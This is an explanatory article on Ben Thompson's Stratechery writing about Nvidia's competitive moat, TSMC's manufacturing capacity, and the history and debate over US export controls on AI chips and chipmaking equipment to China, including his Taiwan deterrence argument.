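# Stratechery on Nvidia, TSMC and US chip export controls on China

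## Ben Thompson, the AI chip supply chain and the US export controls

Ben Thompson is an American analyst who writes Stratechery, a subscription newsletter on the strategy and business of technology companies. He started it in 2013 and has worked on it full-time since 2014, after working at Apple, Microsoft and Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, according to his *About* page. He lived in Taiwan for many years and moved back to the United States in 2025. Much of his writing on computer chips concerns what protects Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, and how far the AI industry depends on TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures them. He has also written for years about whether the United States should keep advanced chips out of China.

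Thompson publishes one free Article a week. Paying subscribers also get three news Updates a week, interviews with chief executives and fellow analysts, and bundled podcasts, including Sharp Tech, which features Thompson, and Sharp China, which features the China analyst Bill Bishop. Subscriptions bring in most of his income. He says he owns no individual stocks in the companies he covers, which include Nvidia, and takes no speaking or consulting fees from them.

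Thompson's readers include technology executives and investors. John Collison, president of the payments company Stripe, said in *An Interview with Ben Thompson by John Collison* that "everyone in tech" reads Stratechery, but he was a friendly host, and Stripe helps Thompson sell subscriptions. There is better evidence that policy analysts read him. *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a brief for the second Trump administration from the International Center for Law & Economics, a research center, relies on Thompson as its main skeptic of the chip rules. His archive page on SMIC, China's main chip manufacturer, also lists three long interviews about the controls with Gregory Allen, an export-control expert.

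### From design to data center

Nvidia's main product is the GPU, a chip that does many calculations in parallel. The design comes from computer graphics. Each small processor on the chip works out what one portion of the screen should show, so a chip with 2,048 of them draws the picture twice as fast as a chip with 1,024. Stratechery's *China Chips and Moore's Law* explains that AI suits the same hardware because training a model and running it (inference) both break down into huge numbers of simple calculations that can happen at once. Large models are spread across many GPUs, and a GPU does nothing useful while it waits for data from other GPUs, so the speed of the links between chips (the interconnect) matters nearly as much as the speed of the chips. Nvidia also supplies CUDA, the software for programming its GPUs, which helps keep customers from leaving.

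Nvidia designs its GPUs, and TSMC manufactures them. TSMC is the largest foundry, a company that makes chips for others, and it produces the world's most advanced chips, mostly in Taiwan. The finished GPUs go into servers, and the biggest buyers are the hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google that run very large cloud data centers. AI labs buy computing power from them or build their own data centers. In the quarter that ended in April 2025, Nvidia earned $39.1 billion of its $44.1 billion in revenue from data centers (Nvidia, 2025).

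### Why China cannot make the same chips

Foundries name each generation of manufacturing process in nanometers. The numbers no longer measure any particular part of the chip, but a smaller number still means more transistors in the same space. According to Thompson, TSMC's 7nm process of 2019 fit about 91 million transistors into a square millimeter, and its 5nm process a year later fit 138 million. The newest processes are called the leading edge. Foundries still use older, cheaper processes, called the trailing edge, to make chips for cars and refrigerators.

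Each new generation of chips depends heavily on lithography, the step in which a machine projects a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer with light. Light of a shorter wavelength can draw finer lines. For many generations, foundries used deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. TSMC's 5nm process was its first to require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a far shorter wavelength. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes EUV machines, and Thompson put their price at around $150 million each in 2023. Chinese companies cannot buy them because the first Trump administration persuaded the Dutch government to block their export to China. The Biden administration later tightened the restrictions.

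SMIC reached 7nm anyway, with DUV machines it already had. The method was known, since TSMC's original 7nm process had also used DUV. The technique, called multi-patterning, splits one dense pattern into two or more sparser ones and prints them in turn on the same layer. Each extra pass takes more time on an expensive machine and adds another chance of error, so each wafer costs more and yields fewer working chips. Processes beyond 7nm need even more passes, which is why foundries with access to EUV switched to it.

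SMIC had a simple 7nm chip on sale by 2022. In 2023 Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and electronics company, put a more complex one in its Mate 60 Pro phone, which caused some alarm in Washington. But Allen, whom ICLE quotes, put SMIC's 7nm output in the "low tens of thousands" of wafers a month, below the hundreds of thousands the company had originally planned.

### Taiwan's disputed status

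Taiwan has its own elected government, army and currency. The People's Republic of China has never ruled the island but claims it as Chinese territory, and has not renounced the use of force to take it. The United States has no formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan but sells it weapons, and has traditionally left open whether it would fight to defend the island. TSMC's main plants are on Taiwan's west coast, roughly a hundred miles across the strait from the mainland, so a war there could cut off the supply of advanced chips to everyone, including China.

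### What the rules restrict

US export controls apply to this supply chain at two points. Chip controls, which Thompson often calls the chip ban, limit which finished AI chips companies may sell to China, and so affect how much computing power it can buy this year. Equipment controls limit sales of the machines that make chips, which affects how much computing power China can produce for itself later. They need the cooperation of allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies build many of those machines. Someone can favor one kind of control and oppose the other, and much of the argument over Thompson's position depends on that distinction.

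The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, writes and enforces these export controls. It usually restricts exports by requiring a license. When BIS reviews applications under a "presumption of denial", the requirement amounts to a ban. BIS also keeps the Entity List of foreign organizations that Americans need a license to supply with controlled goods.

### ZTE and Huawei, 2018 to 2020

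In the first big case, the US punished ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, for breaking sanctions by shipping equipment to Iran and North Korea. ZTE agreed to $1.19 billion in penalties in March 2017. It then told American officials that it was disciplining the staff responsible, but it had paid them full bonuses. In April 2018 BIS responded with a denial order, which barred ZTE from any transaction in goods subject to US export rules and barred everyone else from such transactions with ZTE. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Secretary Ross Announces Activation of ZTE Denial Order* (2018) described the order as unrelated to any trade dispute. The ban lasted about three months. ZTE paid another $1 billion, put $400 million in escrow, replaced its board and accepted a compliance team answerable to BIS for ten years, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce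 Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche* (2018).

The restrictions on Huawei went further because they reached factories outside the United States. BIS had put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, citing among other things an indictment that alleged violations of sanctions on Iran. Huawei could no longer freely buy American goods, but it could still design its own chips and have foreign foundries make them. On May 15, 2020, BIS restricted this with a rule that required a foundry anywhere in the world to get a license to supply Huawei with chips built to Huawei's designs if it used certain American equipment to make them. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Addresses Huawei's Efforts to Undermine Entity List* justified the rule by saying that Huawei was getting around the 2019 listing by ordering from overseas foundries. TSMC was the most important of these foundries.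 The legal basis was the foreign direct product rule, which treats a foreign item as subject to US law because American technology helped to make it. Later controls also rely heavily on it.

### From companies to a whole country, 2022 to 2024

On October 7, 2022, the Biden administration moved from restricting individual Chinese companies to restricting China as a whole. BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) announced license requirements for the most powerful AI chips and for anything destined for a Chinese supercomputer. Licenses were also required for equipment going to factories in China that made chips above a certain level, which for processors meant modern transistor designs at 16 or 14nm and below. BIS would presume denial for Chinese-owned factories and judge applications for multinationals' factories case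 by case. Americans also needed a license to help any factory making such chips. BIS said China was using advanced chips to develop weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, and to speed up military decisions. It also cited surveillance and human rights abuses.

The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it was both very fast and had an interconnect of at least 600 gigabytes a second, the speed of Nvidia's A100. Nvidia brought out the A800, a version of the A100 with the interconnect cut to 400, and later the H800, a version of the newer and faster H100 that also had a slower interconnect. Both were legal to sell. The slower links made training more expensive for Chinese labs but didn't prevent it. DeepSeek, the Chinese lab whose R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025, used H800s. According to ICLE, DeepSeek's engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to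 manage communication with other chips.

BIS closed the gap on October 17, 2023. *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (BIS, 2023) explains that BIS dropped the interconnect test and required a license for any chip that exceeded either a limit on total performance or a new limit on performance density (performance relative to the chip's area). The density limit was meant to prevent another workaround. BIS also extended the license requirement to companies headquartered in China wherever they operated, so that they could not buy through foreign subsidiaries, and added more types of chipmaking equipment to the controls. Nvidia designed another chip for the Chinese market, the H20, to stay within the new limits.

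The December 2, 2024 update dealt mostly with China's ability to make its own chips. BIS added 24 types of manufacturing equipment and three types of software tools to the controls, and put 140 more organizations on the Entity List, including chip factories and toolmakers. It also restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip and keeps it supplied with data. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) said the controls were meant to slow China's development of AI with military uses and to impair the growth of a Chinese chip industry that could do without foreign suppliers. The second aim was more openly industrial than those BIS had set out in 2022.

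### The diffusion rule and its withdrawal, 2025

A week before leaving office, the Biden administration extended the chip controls to most of the world. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) announced the change, known as the diffusion rule, on January 13. Close allies could keep buying advanced chips freely. Most other countries got an allocation, and BIS would presume to approve licenses until a country used it up, then deny them. China stayed under a presumption of denial. American cloud companies that wanted a single authorization to build abroad had to keep at least half of their controlled chips in the United States. For the first time, BIS also controlled model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, but only for closed models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. Officials worried that restricted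 chips were reaching China through third countries, and they wanted the largest training centers to stay in the United States and allied countries.

The AI Diffusion Rule never took full effect. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS objected that the rule would have burdened companies with paperwork and insulted dozens of friendly countries by ranking them in a second tier. BIS was no softer on China in the same announcement, warning companies around the world about the risks of using Huawei's Ascend AI chips and of letting Chinese models train on American chips.

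### The H20 and the H200

By then the administration had restricted the H20. On April 9, 2025 it told Nvidia that exports of the chip to China would need a license, and five days later that the requirement would last indefinitely. Officials were concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer, according to the Bangkok Post's *Nvidia expects $5.5 bn hit as US targets chips sent to China*. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the order. It took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase commitments it could no longer use, and expected to lose about $8 billion in sales the next quarter.

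The government reversed course within about three months. In July, after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump, Nvidia announced that it was applying to sell the H20 again and that the government had assured it of licenses. S&P Global reported that some lawmakers asked Trump to reconsider.

On December 8, 2025, Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, to "approved customers" in China and that the government would take 25% of the proceeds. The H200 was not cut down for export, and SiliconANGLE's *Trump agrees to let Nvidia sell more powerful H200 GPUs* (2025) noted that it is only one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Trump argued that the sales would support American jobs and manufacturing and benefit taxpayers.

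The formal rule followed in January 2026. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, exporters had to certify that enough supply remained for American buyers and that they had safeguards covering who the customer was and who could use the chips remotely. An independent laboratory in the United States also had to test the chips before export.

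Because of that last condition, an H200 made in Taiwan would have to enter the United States before it could go to China. Shipments to China from anywhere else still faced a presumption of denial, as Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) points out. On January 14, a day after BIS issued the rule, the White House announced a 25% tariff on chips in the same performance class, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Together, the two measures look like a way to collect Trump's 25% at the American border.

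It was unclear whether there would be much to collect. Reuters' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025) had reported in December that Beijing was telling Chinese companies not to use American technology, and David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said China was "rejecting" the H200.

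## What protects Nvidia and why TSMC limits AI growth

Nvidia's profit margins exceed 70%, and Thompson's explanation for them has changed. In 2022 he mainly credited CUDA. By late 2026 he thought that AI was eroding CUDA's advantage, and that Nvidia's strength came more from its complete computing systems and the scarce supplies it had reserved.

### How CUDA sells chips

Huang described Nvidia's early history to Thompson in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang about Manufacturing Intelligence*, published in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT. Nvidia's first chips performed a fixed set of graphics functions. Huang feared that every company's graphics chips would eventually be good enough, leaving Nvidia with a commodity. So Nvidia made its chips programmable, which at first let game artists create their own visual effects. From 2006, CUDA let scientists and others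 use the same chips for calculations unrelated to graphics.

A programmable chip is of little use without programs, and programmers prefer to write for machines that many people already own. Nvidia therefore built CUDA into every chip it sold, from gaming cards to data center GPUs, so each sale to a gamer also added a computer that could run CUDA programs. As this installed base grew, more developers wrote for it. Their programs, along with Nvidia's libraries of ready-made code, gave new buyers a reason to choose Nvidia, which enlarged the installed base further. Huang also insisted that each new generation of chips run the software written for the previous one, so old programs ran faster on new chips and Nvidia never had to rebuild its base of users and software. A competitor would have to build both from nothing, even if its chip were equally good.

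Starting the loop was expensive. The first programmable chips had extra transistors that existing games didn't use, which raised the chips' cost and reduced Nvidia's margins. Nvidia learned from its first programming language, C for Graphics, that the processors on a chip needed to share memory or they lost much of their speed. It also had to build a team to write compilers, which turn a programmer's code into instructions for the chip, and persuade developers to try the technology.

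Thompson compared Nvidia to Apple, which also designs its software and hardware together. Nvidia gives CUDA away and earns its money on the chips that run it. Thompson interviewed Huang again in September 2022 and March 2023. In the introduction to Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls, AI Factories* (2025), he recalled how hard Huang had been trying in those years to make the world see the technology's potential, a problem Nvidia no longer had by 2025.

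### From chips to whole data centers

Training a large AI model across thousands of GPUs depends on the network as well as the chips, so Nvidia had to sell more than chips. It bought the networking company Mellanox in 2019 and moved part of the computing into the network. Its newer racks link 72 GPUs tightly enough to work almost as one machine. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026), Huang called the engineering behind those links "backbreaking work" and admitted that customers had suffered through it too.

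Huang now describes Nvidia's product as an "AI factory", meaning an entire data center. He put the cost of a one-gigawatt site at $50–60 billion, with about $15–17 billion going to land, power and the building, and the rest to computing, networking and storage. When suppliers design these parts separately, each adds its own safety margin, and the site wastes power and money. Nvidia offers to design the parts together. Huang also thinks no customer will risk $50 billion without some confidence that the whole site will work.

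The same thinking took Nvidia into CPUs, the general-purpose processors that Huang had often disparaged, though he told Thompson he was never against them. AI agents search databases and run other programs, and much of that work happens on CPUs while expensive GPUs wait for the results. Cloud companies rent out CPUs by the core, so they have favored ones with hundreds of slower cores. Nvidia instead designed its Vera CPU to finish each task quickly, and Huang says it can move three times as much data per core as any earlier CPU.

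Nvidia also hired the team of Groq, a startup that designed chips for running AI models very fast, and licensed its technology. A data center produces the most total output when it serves many users at once, and less when it answers each user as quickly as possible. Thompson pointed out that a year earlier Huang had presented GPUs, with scheduling software called Dynamo, as able to cover that whole range. Huang replied that they still covered it better than any other system, but that Groq's chips could extend it at the fast end. Nvidia now plans to divide the work of generating each piece of text between GPUs and Groq's chips. Huang recommends the combination to companies that sell coding agents, since their customers will pay for speed, but he said it isn't worth the expense for a company with mostly free users.

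Stratechery noted in 2025 that Nvidia wanted to sell to both hyperscalers and ordinary businesses, and would sell customers only the parts they wanted instead of requiring them to buy the whole system. The two markets have since diverged, and in May 2026 Nvidia began separating them in its financial reporting. According to Stratechery, Nvidia is fighting commoditization at the hyperscalers, while it runs the whole stack for everyone else.

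### How language models weaken CUDA

Four days after Huang resigned as chief executive in November 2026, Thompson (2026) reconsidered in *Obituaries* how long Nvidia could keep its margins. He argued that large language models had made Nvidia rich but also created its greatest risks.

CUDA mattered most when developers wrote programs directly for GPUs. Most developers now build on a language model through its API, the interface other programs use to call it, and never deal with the chip underneath. Relatively few companies therefore choose which chips to use. One of them, Anthropic, raised its money from Amazon and Google, so it had to learn to use the chips those companies design, Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPU. This was difficult, but Anthropic can now run its models on any chip, and though it still uses Nvidia's, it no longer depends on them.

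Thompson considers the third risk the most devastating. If AI can write software this well, he argues, any advantage built on software will eventually disappear, because competitors can recreate what took Nvidia two decades to build. Huang gave this argument some support in March, when he said that all of Nvidia's software engineers used coding agents and that many hadn't written a line of code in a while. But Huang expects agents to use databases and other existing tools much faster than people do, which would make Nvidia's libraries for speeding up those tools more valuable.

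Dylan Patel, who founded the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, thinks people misunderstand the CUDA advantage. In a podcast interview that 龙 summarized in *SemiAnalysis创始人：推理或超越石油成全球最大市场* (2026), he said it comes from the design of open models. DeepSeek, for example, designed its model to suit Nvidia's Hopper chips, and the model runs poorly on TPUs. Anthropic's models have a different design that suits TPUs better, and Patel said TPUs handle nearly all of Anthropic's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. If he is right, better coding tools will erode Nvidia's position more slowly than Thompson expects, because an AI can rewrite the code that runs a model on a new chip, but changing the model's design usually means training it again.

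Thompson regards Nvidia's networking and systems as more durable protection than CUDA, although Google, and through it Anthropic, challenges them too. Businesses and governments that want their own hardware can buy a working system from Nvidia instead of designing one, as can neoclouds, newer cloud companies that rent out mostly Nvidia chips.

### Huang's answer on custom chips

Huang doesn't accept that Anthropic shows where the market is going, calling it "a unique instance and not a trend" in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Jensen Huang*, a 2026 interview. According to Podcast Digest's *Jensen Huang*, a summary of the interview, he attributed all the growth in both TPUs and Trainium to Anthropic and called OpenAI's deals for other chips a hedge. He regretted not understanding Anthropic's position early enough. No venture capitalist would put $5–10 billion into an AI lab, so Anthropic took the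 money from companies with their own chips.

He also disputes how much customers save by switching to custom chips. MBI Deep Dives' *Huang Isn't Planning to Wake Up a Loser* quotes him as saying that margins on those chips are "really quite high" as well. A company that drops Nvidia may therefore pay a high markup to another chip company instead.

The point about cost is fair, but even if Anthropic is a "unique instance", it is one of the world's largest buyers of computing power, and being able to go elsewhere lets it bargain with Nvidia even if it stays. Liang (2026), in *Anthropic's multi-platform AI strategy pressures Nvidia pricing power*, reported in October that this bargaining power was already affecting Nvidia. Google also doesn't need outside customers to justify the TPU. MBI Deep Dives points to its enormous internal demand, from search and YouTube to its Gemini models.

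Nvidia's reported margins may also understate the pressure on it. In an August 2026 podcast that 龙 summarized in *AI热潮的终局，是19世纪铁路泡沫？*, Thompson said Nvidia was providing 25% guarantees in return for neoclouds' commitments to buy computing power until 2030. The guarantees let neoclouds borrow more cheaply because Nvidia carries part of the risk. Thompson called this a price cut that doesn't appear in the margin. He named Google and Amazon as the real long-term threat because both can raise capital more cheaply than Nvidia's smaller customers and are moving toward selling their chips to others. In *Nvidia’s Risky Business*, published the same month, Thompson (2026) had argued that Nvidia was significantly expanding the risk of the whole AI buildout by finding new ways for its customers to raise money.

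### Why a shortage of power favors Nvidia

Nvidia's position improves if data centers can't get more electricity. If a company can't get more than 100 megawatts, a cheaper chip that produces half as many tokens (the small chunks of text that models process) per megawatt would halve the company's possible output for as long as it used that chip. The lower purchase price might not make up for the lost output. Huang built much of a 2025 keynote around output per megawatt, as Thompson recalled in "AI on the Ballot", an Article reprinted in Thompson and Sharp (2026), in *2026.46*. At the time, Amazon was renting out its Trainium chips at a large discount to Nvidia's H100. Huang spent the keynote criticizing the H100, his own older product, because his newest chips produced far more from the same power.

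Thompson returned to the argument after the November 2026 elections because he now saw politics as the tightest limit on AI. Opponents of data centers won nearly all the local ballot measures he looked at. Texas, which has more than a quarter of the US capacity planned through 2030, elected a governor who had promised a moratorium on construction.

Thompson called this a "mixed bag" for Nvidia. In the short term it loses, since fewer data centers need fewer chips. The neoclouds, which buy almost nothing but Nvidia's full racks, will struggle most to get permits and loans, and Nvidia has guaranteed many of them. The hyperscalers already have sites, and they are best able to replace Nvidia's chips with their own. But they could also get more out of those sites by refilling them with new Nvidia chips. Thompson thinks Nvidia would find it very difficult to maintain its margins in the very long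 run without limits on power or building. Those limits make its efficiency worth a lot of money, provided that Google and Amazon don't catch up.

### The TSMC brake

Scarce manufacturing capacity helps Nvidia as well. Thompson credits Huang with convincing reluctant Asian suppliers that the AI boom was real and with reserving most of their output. Google and Amazon also need TSMC to make their chips, so any company trying to replace Nvidia must compete with it for space in the same factories. *NVIDIA is doing the iPhone thing* (Birchler, 2026) quotes Thompson comparing Nvidia to Apple in the early years of the iPhone, when revenue was easy to forecast because it depended on how many phones Apple could make.

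TSMC decides how much capacity there is. In Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, from January 2026, Thompson argued that its caution was slowing the whole industry. TSMC raised its capital expenditure sharply in 2021, during the pandemic chip shortage, then kept it roughly flat. Spending fell in 2023 and 2024, while the hyperscalers greatly increased theirs in response to ChatGPT. TSMC's spending rose 37% to $41 billion in 2025, and the company planned to spend $52–56 billion in 2026, about 32% more at the midpoint.

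TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said a new factory takes two to three years to build, so the company's 2026 spending would add almost nothing to chip supply that year and only a little in 2027. He hoped the gap between supply and demand would narrow in 2028–29. The shortage of early 2026 therefore resulted largely from decisions TSMC had made two or three years earlier. Thompson expected TSMC's limited capacity to slow AI growth even more, because the hyperscalers were still increasing their spending faster than TSMC was.

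Thompson's evidence that chips were the bottleneck is good but not conclusive. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta had all reported more demand than they could serve, and Wei said cloud companies had told him to worry about silicon because they had arranged their power years earlier. Yet after the Amazon results that Thompson quotes, Stratechery itself wrote that Amazon was constrained by power, not chips. When Thompson suggested to Huang in March that chips were the tighter limit, Huang answered that everything was close: "You couldn't double anything, really." He most wished for faster construction of sites with power.

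### Why TSMC is cautious, and who pays for it

Thompson thinks TSMC's caution about building factories makes sense for TSMC. Nearly all of a foundry's costs are capital expenditure. Once it has built a factory, it records part of the cost as depreciation every year, whether or not customers order enough chips to fill it. A software company can cut some of its costs when demand falls, but a foundry with empty factories mostly can't, and the excess capacity pushes down prices for years. Wei said he was "very nervous" about spending more than $50 billion and that carelessness would be "a big disaster".

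If TSMC builds too little capacity, however, it misses some extra profit, while its customers miss far more because hyperscalers without enough chips have to turn away business. Thompson describes this as TSMC shifting its risk onto the hyperscalers, and thinks their lost revenue could reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2028. These losses are easier to ignore than the cost of an empty factory because they never appear in anyone's accounts.

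Stratechery argues that only competition would get TSMC to build more. Begging won't help, because TSMC has already declined to take on that risk. With no serious rival, TSMC loses little by building slowly, because customers it can't serve today have to wait. If they could go to Intel or Samsung, TSMC might lose them for good. A viable competitor would also add factories.

Intel and Samsung can't become viable without large customers, and each customer has good reasons to stay with TSMC. Moving a chip design to another company's process takes years. The new process may be worse, the service probably will be, and a failed product costs far more than the company could save on manufacturing. The first big customer to commit to Intel would also carry most of the risk, while its competitors would share the benefit if TSMC responded by building more. Thompson argues that the hyperscalers underestimate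 what the shortage costs them. He expects that cost, more than fear of a war over Taiwan, to persuade them to support a second supplier.

Customers could also take on some of TSMC's risk directly, for example by paying for capacity in advance. Wallstreetcn's *In-depth interview with the founder of Stratechery* (2026) reports that in February Thompson warned of a chip shortage in 2029 and said the technology giants needed to share the risk of building factories.

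### TSMC and Intel since January 2026

In April TSMC announced more capacity for its 3nm process. According to SemiWiki's account of the earnings call, this includes a factory in Arizona, where the building is finished and volume production is due to start in the second half of 2027, and a plant in Japan due in 2028. But Thompson wrote in the summary of his Update that the results suggested TSMC's leadership was "not truly bought into the AI growth story".

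TSMC's budget increase in July was harder to dismiss. The company added $8 billion to its 2026 capital budget, bringing the midpoint to $62 billion, and raised its revenue growth target to more than 40%, according to Morningstar's *Taiwan Semiconductor Earnings*. At that midpoint, capital expenditure would rise by about half in a year, well above the 32% increase Thompson criticized in January. Wei also said spending over the next three years would be significantly higher than over the past three, according to LongYield's *TSMC the AI Foundry Prints Again* (2026).

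These spending increases fit Thompson's argument about timing, because factories that TSMC started in 2026 will still not produce much before 2028. *TSMC postQ* (Qasim and Tyagi, 2026) reports a second-quarter gross margin of 67.7%, which is also what one would expect from a supplier with more orders than it can fill. But the increases count against Thompson's claim that only competition would make TSMC invest more. TSMC raised its spending twice in two years while it still dominated the market, and strong demand seems to have been enough.

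TSMC had little to fear from Intel. In January Stratechery called Intel's results disappointing because the company had sold off capacity it could now have used. In April they were very impressive, but mainly because AI had increased demand for Intel's own CPUs, which is little evidence that other companies want Intel to make their chips. By November they were disappointing again, with a weak forecast for 2027. Andrew Sharp, Thompson's podcast co-host, wrote in their weekly summary that Intel's foundry dreams "continue to flounder". He contrasted Intel's flat consumer sales with AMD's booming sales to businesses. AMD relies on TSMC to make its chips, so even a CPU boom has brought TSMC more work.

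Samsung has done somewhat better. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* reports that Samsung has entered Nvidia's data center supply chain and won orders for two generations of Tesla's AI chips, although Tesla is developing them with TSMC as well. SemiAnalysis expects the shortage of 3nm capacity to push more customers toward Samsung and Intel. Thompson hoped for roughly this shift, but it has been small so far.

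His view of the bottleneck had changed by November. In "AI on the Ballot" he wrote that the industry had been short of computing power, "but that ramped", and that it was now short of memory, with political opposition the final and perhaps hardest limit. This is hard to reconcile with his January prediction that the TSMC brake would only tighten. It also makes Wei's caution look wiser. If voters keep companies from building data centers, the industry will need fewer chips in 2028 than the hyperscalers planned for, and TSMC would be paying for empty factories if it had expanded to meet those plans.

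## Why Thompson would sell China chips but not chipmaking equipment

Since February 2025, Thompson has argued that US export policy toward China is backwards. He would let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's best chips and let Huawei have its own designs made at TSMC, but he wants the US to stop selling China the machines it needs to make advanced chips itself. His main reason is that the more China depends on TSMC, the more it would lose by attacking Taiwan. Thompson first made that point in 2020, but for years afterward he accepted the chip controls as reasonable.

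### From ZTE to Huawei's phone, 2018 to 2023

When the US cut off ZTE in 2018, Thompson predicted that China would respond by making more of its own chips. China had found it cheaper to buy high-precision components from the United States, Taiwan and Japan, and he expected the ban to change that, though slowly. He quoted the prediction in *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*, the February 2025 Stratechery Article that set out his current position. But in 2019 he also wrote that if there was a new tech cold war, China had fired most of the first shots over a decade earlier, according to the summary in his *ZTE* archive.

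In Stratechery's *Chips and Geopolitics*, published in May 2020, Thompson pointed out that Chinese missiles could easily reach TSMC's factories, and said technology companies would eventually have to choose between the US and China. After the US barred Huawei from using TSMC that year, he also argued that TSMC helped deter war, because both countries needed it and a war would probably damage it. Cutting China off from TSMC would weaken that deterrent.

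Thompson still saw the case for the much broader controls of October 2022. The ban "makes logical sense", he wrote in the published summary of his Update, "even as it makes the status quo more fragile". About three weeks after the ban, in Stratechery's *Chips and China*, he considered its short-, medium- and long-term effects. In the medium term, it would hurt Chinese AI, as the Biden administration intended. In the long run, the US might lose a permanent economic advantage, because without the ban nobody would have had a good reason to compete with TSMC or ASML. He worried most about the short run. The ban had "raised my concern level significantly" about Taiwan, though he still thought war unlikely because it would ruin both economies.

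A year later, in Stratechery in October 2023, he took the ban as settled and argued that its success depended on two conditions. The first was that chips kept getting faster and cheaper, so that China would fall further behind each year if it stayed at 7nm. That made EUV machines the most important thing to withhold. The second was that AI kept needing large numbers of chips working together, which is why he thought BIS was right to close the gap that had let Nvidia sell the H800. On this view, the benefits of the ban would come in 2030 or later, and Huawei's 7nm phone did not show that the ban had failed. He admitted that Chinese competitors might undercut American chip companies in 20 years, but thought it was too late to avoid that risk.

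### The change in early 2025

Thompson was still torn in January 2025. He wrote in the summary of his January 14 Update that the motive for the diffusion rule made sense, but that the precedent and the second-order effects were "worrisome". Two weeks later, in a Stratechery Article about DeepSeek, he wrote that software and know-how can't be embargoed but chips can, and that the US was "justified in keeping them away from China".

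Thompson raised most of his later doubts in the same Article. He thought earlier versions of the ban had led directly to DeepSeek's methods for working around slow links between chips, and that the same methods would help Chinese companies get more out of Huawei's Ascend chips. He also disliked the thinking behind the ban, which he described as competing by denying China past innovations instead of producing new ones.

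Four weeks after that, he called for the chip ban to end. DeepSeek had made him doubt that the US could cut China off from AI at all. Meanwhile, American AI companies had become far more dependent on TSMC, and the second Trump administration had made Taiwan's future harder to predict. Thompson thought Trump might be preparing to defend Taiwan or to accept China as the dominant power in Asia, and that in both cases a crisis would come in Taiwan.

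Thompson was not certain about any of this. "Ending the chip ban might be a mistake," he wrote in the summary of a follow-up Update on Stratechery's *Trade* page. He hoped that people who wanted tighter controls would admit they could be wrong too.

### The argument from Taiwan

Thompson's February 2025 argument has these steps, with one addition from January 2026:

1. China needs chips from TSMC, and a war over Taiwan would probably destroy TSMC's factories. That gives China a strong reason to leave the island alone.
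2. The controls weaken this reason. Chinese companies that can't buy the best chips learn to manage with SMIC's factories, Huawei's Ascend chips and more efficient models.
3. American dependence on TSMC is growing at the same time. Nvidia's GPUs come from TSMC, and so do the chips that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta design for themselves.
4. Until now, China has had reason to wait, because its military and industrial position relative to the US improves each year. If the US were about to gain a decisive lead in military AI, and China had no way to follow, waiting would become the more dangerous choice.
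5. China could end that lead without invading. As Thompson added in Stratechery in January 2026, missiles alone could destroy the factories on which American AI depends.

He concludes that the US should make China need TSMC again, and use the time this buys to build more chips at home.

Thompson's argument is meant to hold whether or not the controls work. If they fail, China gets advanced AI anyway and needs TSMC less. If they succeed, the US gains a lead that might provoke an attack. He can't give both dangers full weight, because they depend on opposite outcomes, but he can object to the policy without knowing which outcome to expect.

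This also makes his position less dependent on slow AI progress than it may seem. ICLE associates his skepticism with a future where the most important advances take ten years or more, by which time China would have its own chips. His warnings about Chinese competition fit that future, but the fourth step is stronger if AI advances quickly, because the sooner the US approaches a decisive lead, the sooner China has a reason to strike.

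In January 2026 Thompson used the argument against Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, who had compared selling H200s to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson replied that when the US briefly had a monopoly on nuclear weapons, it did not depend on factories its rival could easily destroy.

Thompson's argument depends heavily on how much Beijing cares about chips. He also credits other factors with keeping the peace, such as military strength, trade and the credibility of each side's threats. Defense Priorities, a foreign-policy think tank, considers TSMC a weak deterrent because Beijing might accept enormous economic costs if it thought it was losing its chance at reunification.

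### Why old chips worry him too

Thompson has argued since 2022 that the US would find TSMC's older chips harder to replace than its leading-edge chips, which are the focus of most discussion of Taiwan. Intel was then only three to five years behind TSMC at the leading edge, so the US would still have had a fairly advanced manufacturer if it lost TSMC. But the US had very little capacity to make the cheap chips used in cars and appliances.

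He traces the shortage to the histories of TSMC and Intel. TSMC makes chips for thousands of customers, many of whom want the same part for as long as they sell the product that uses it, so it can keep a factory running for decades. One plant from 1990 was still working in 2022, and because TSMC had already paid for its old factories, nearly all their revenue was profit. Intel made mostly its own processors and always wanted the newest manufacturing process, so it sold its old equipment or reused it for the next generation. A company that built a new American factory for older types of chips would have to recover its construction costs while competing with plants that are already paid for.

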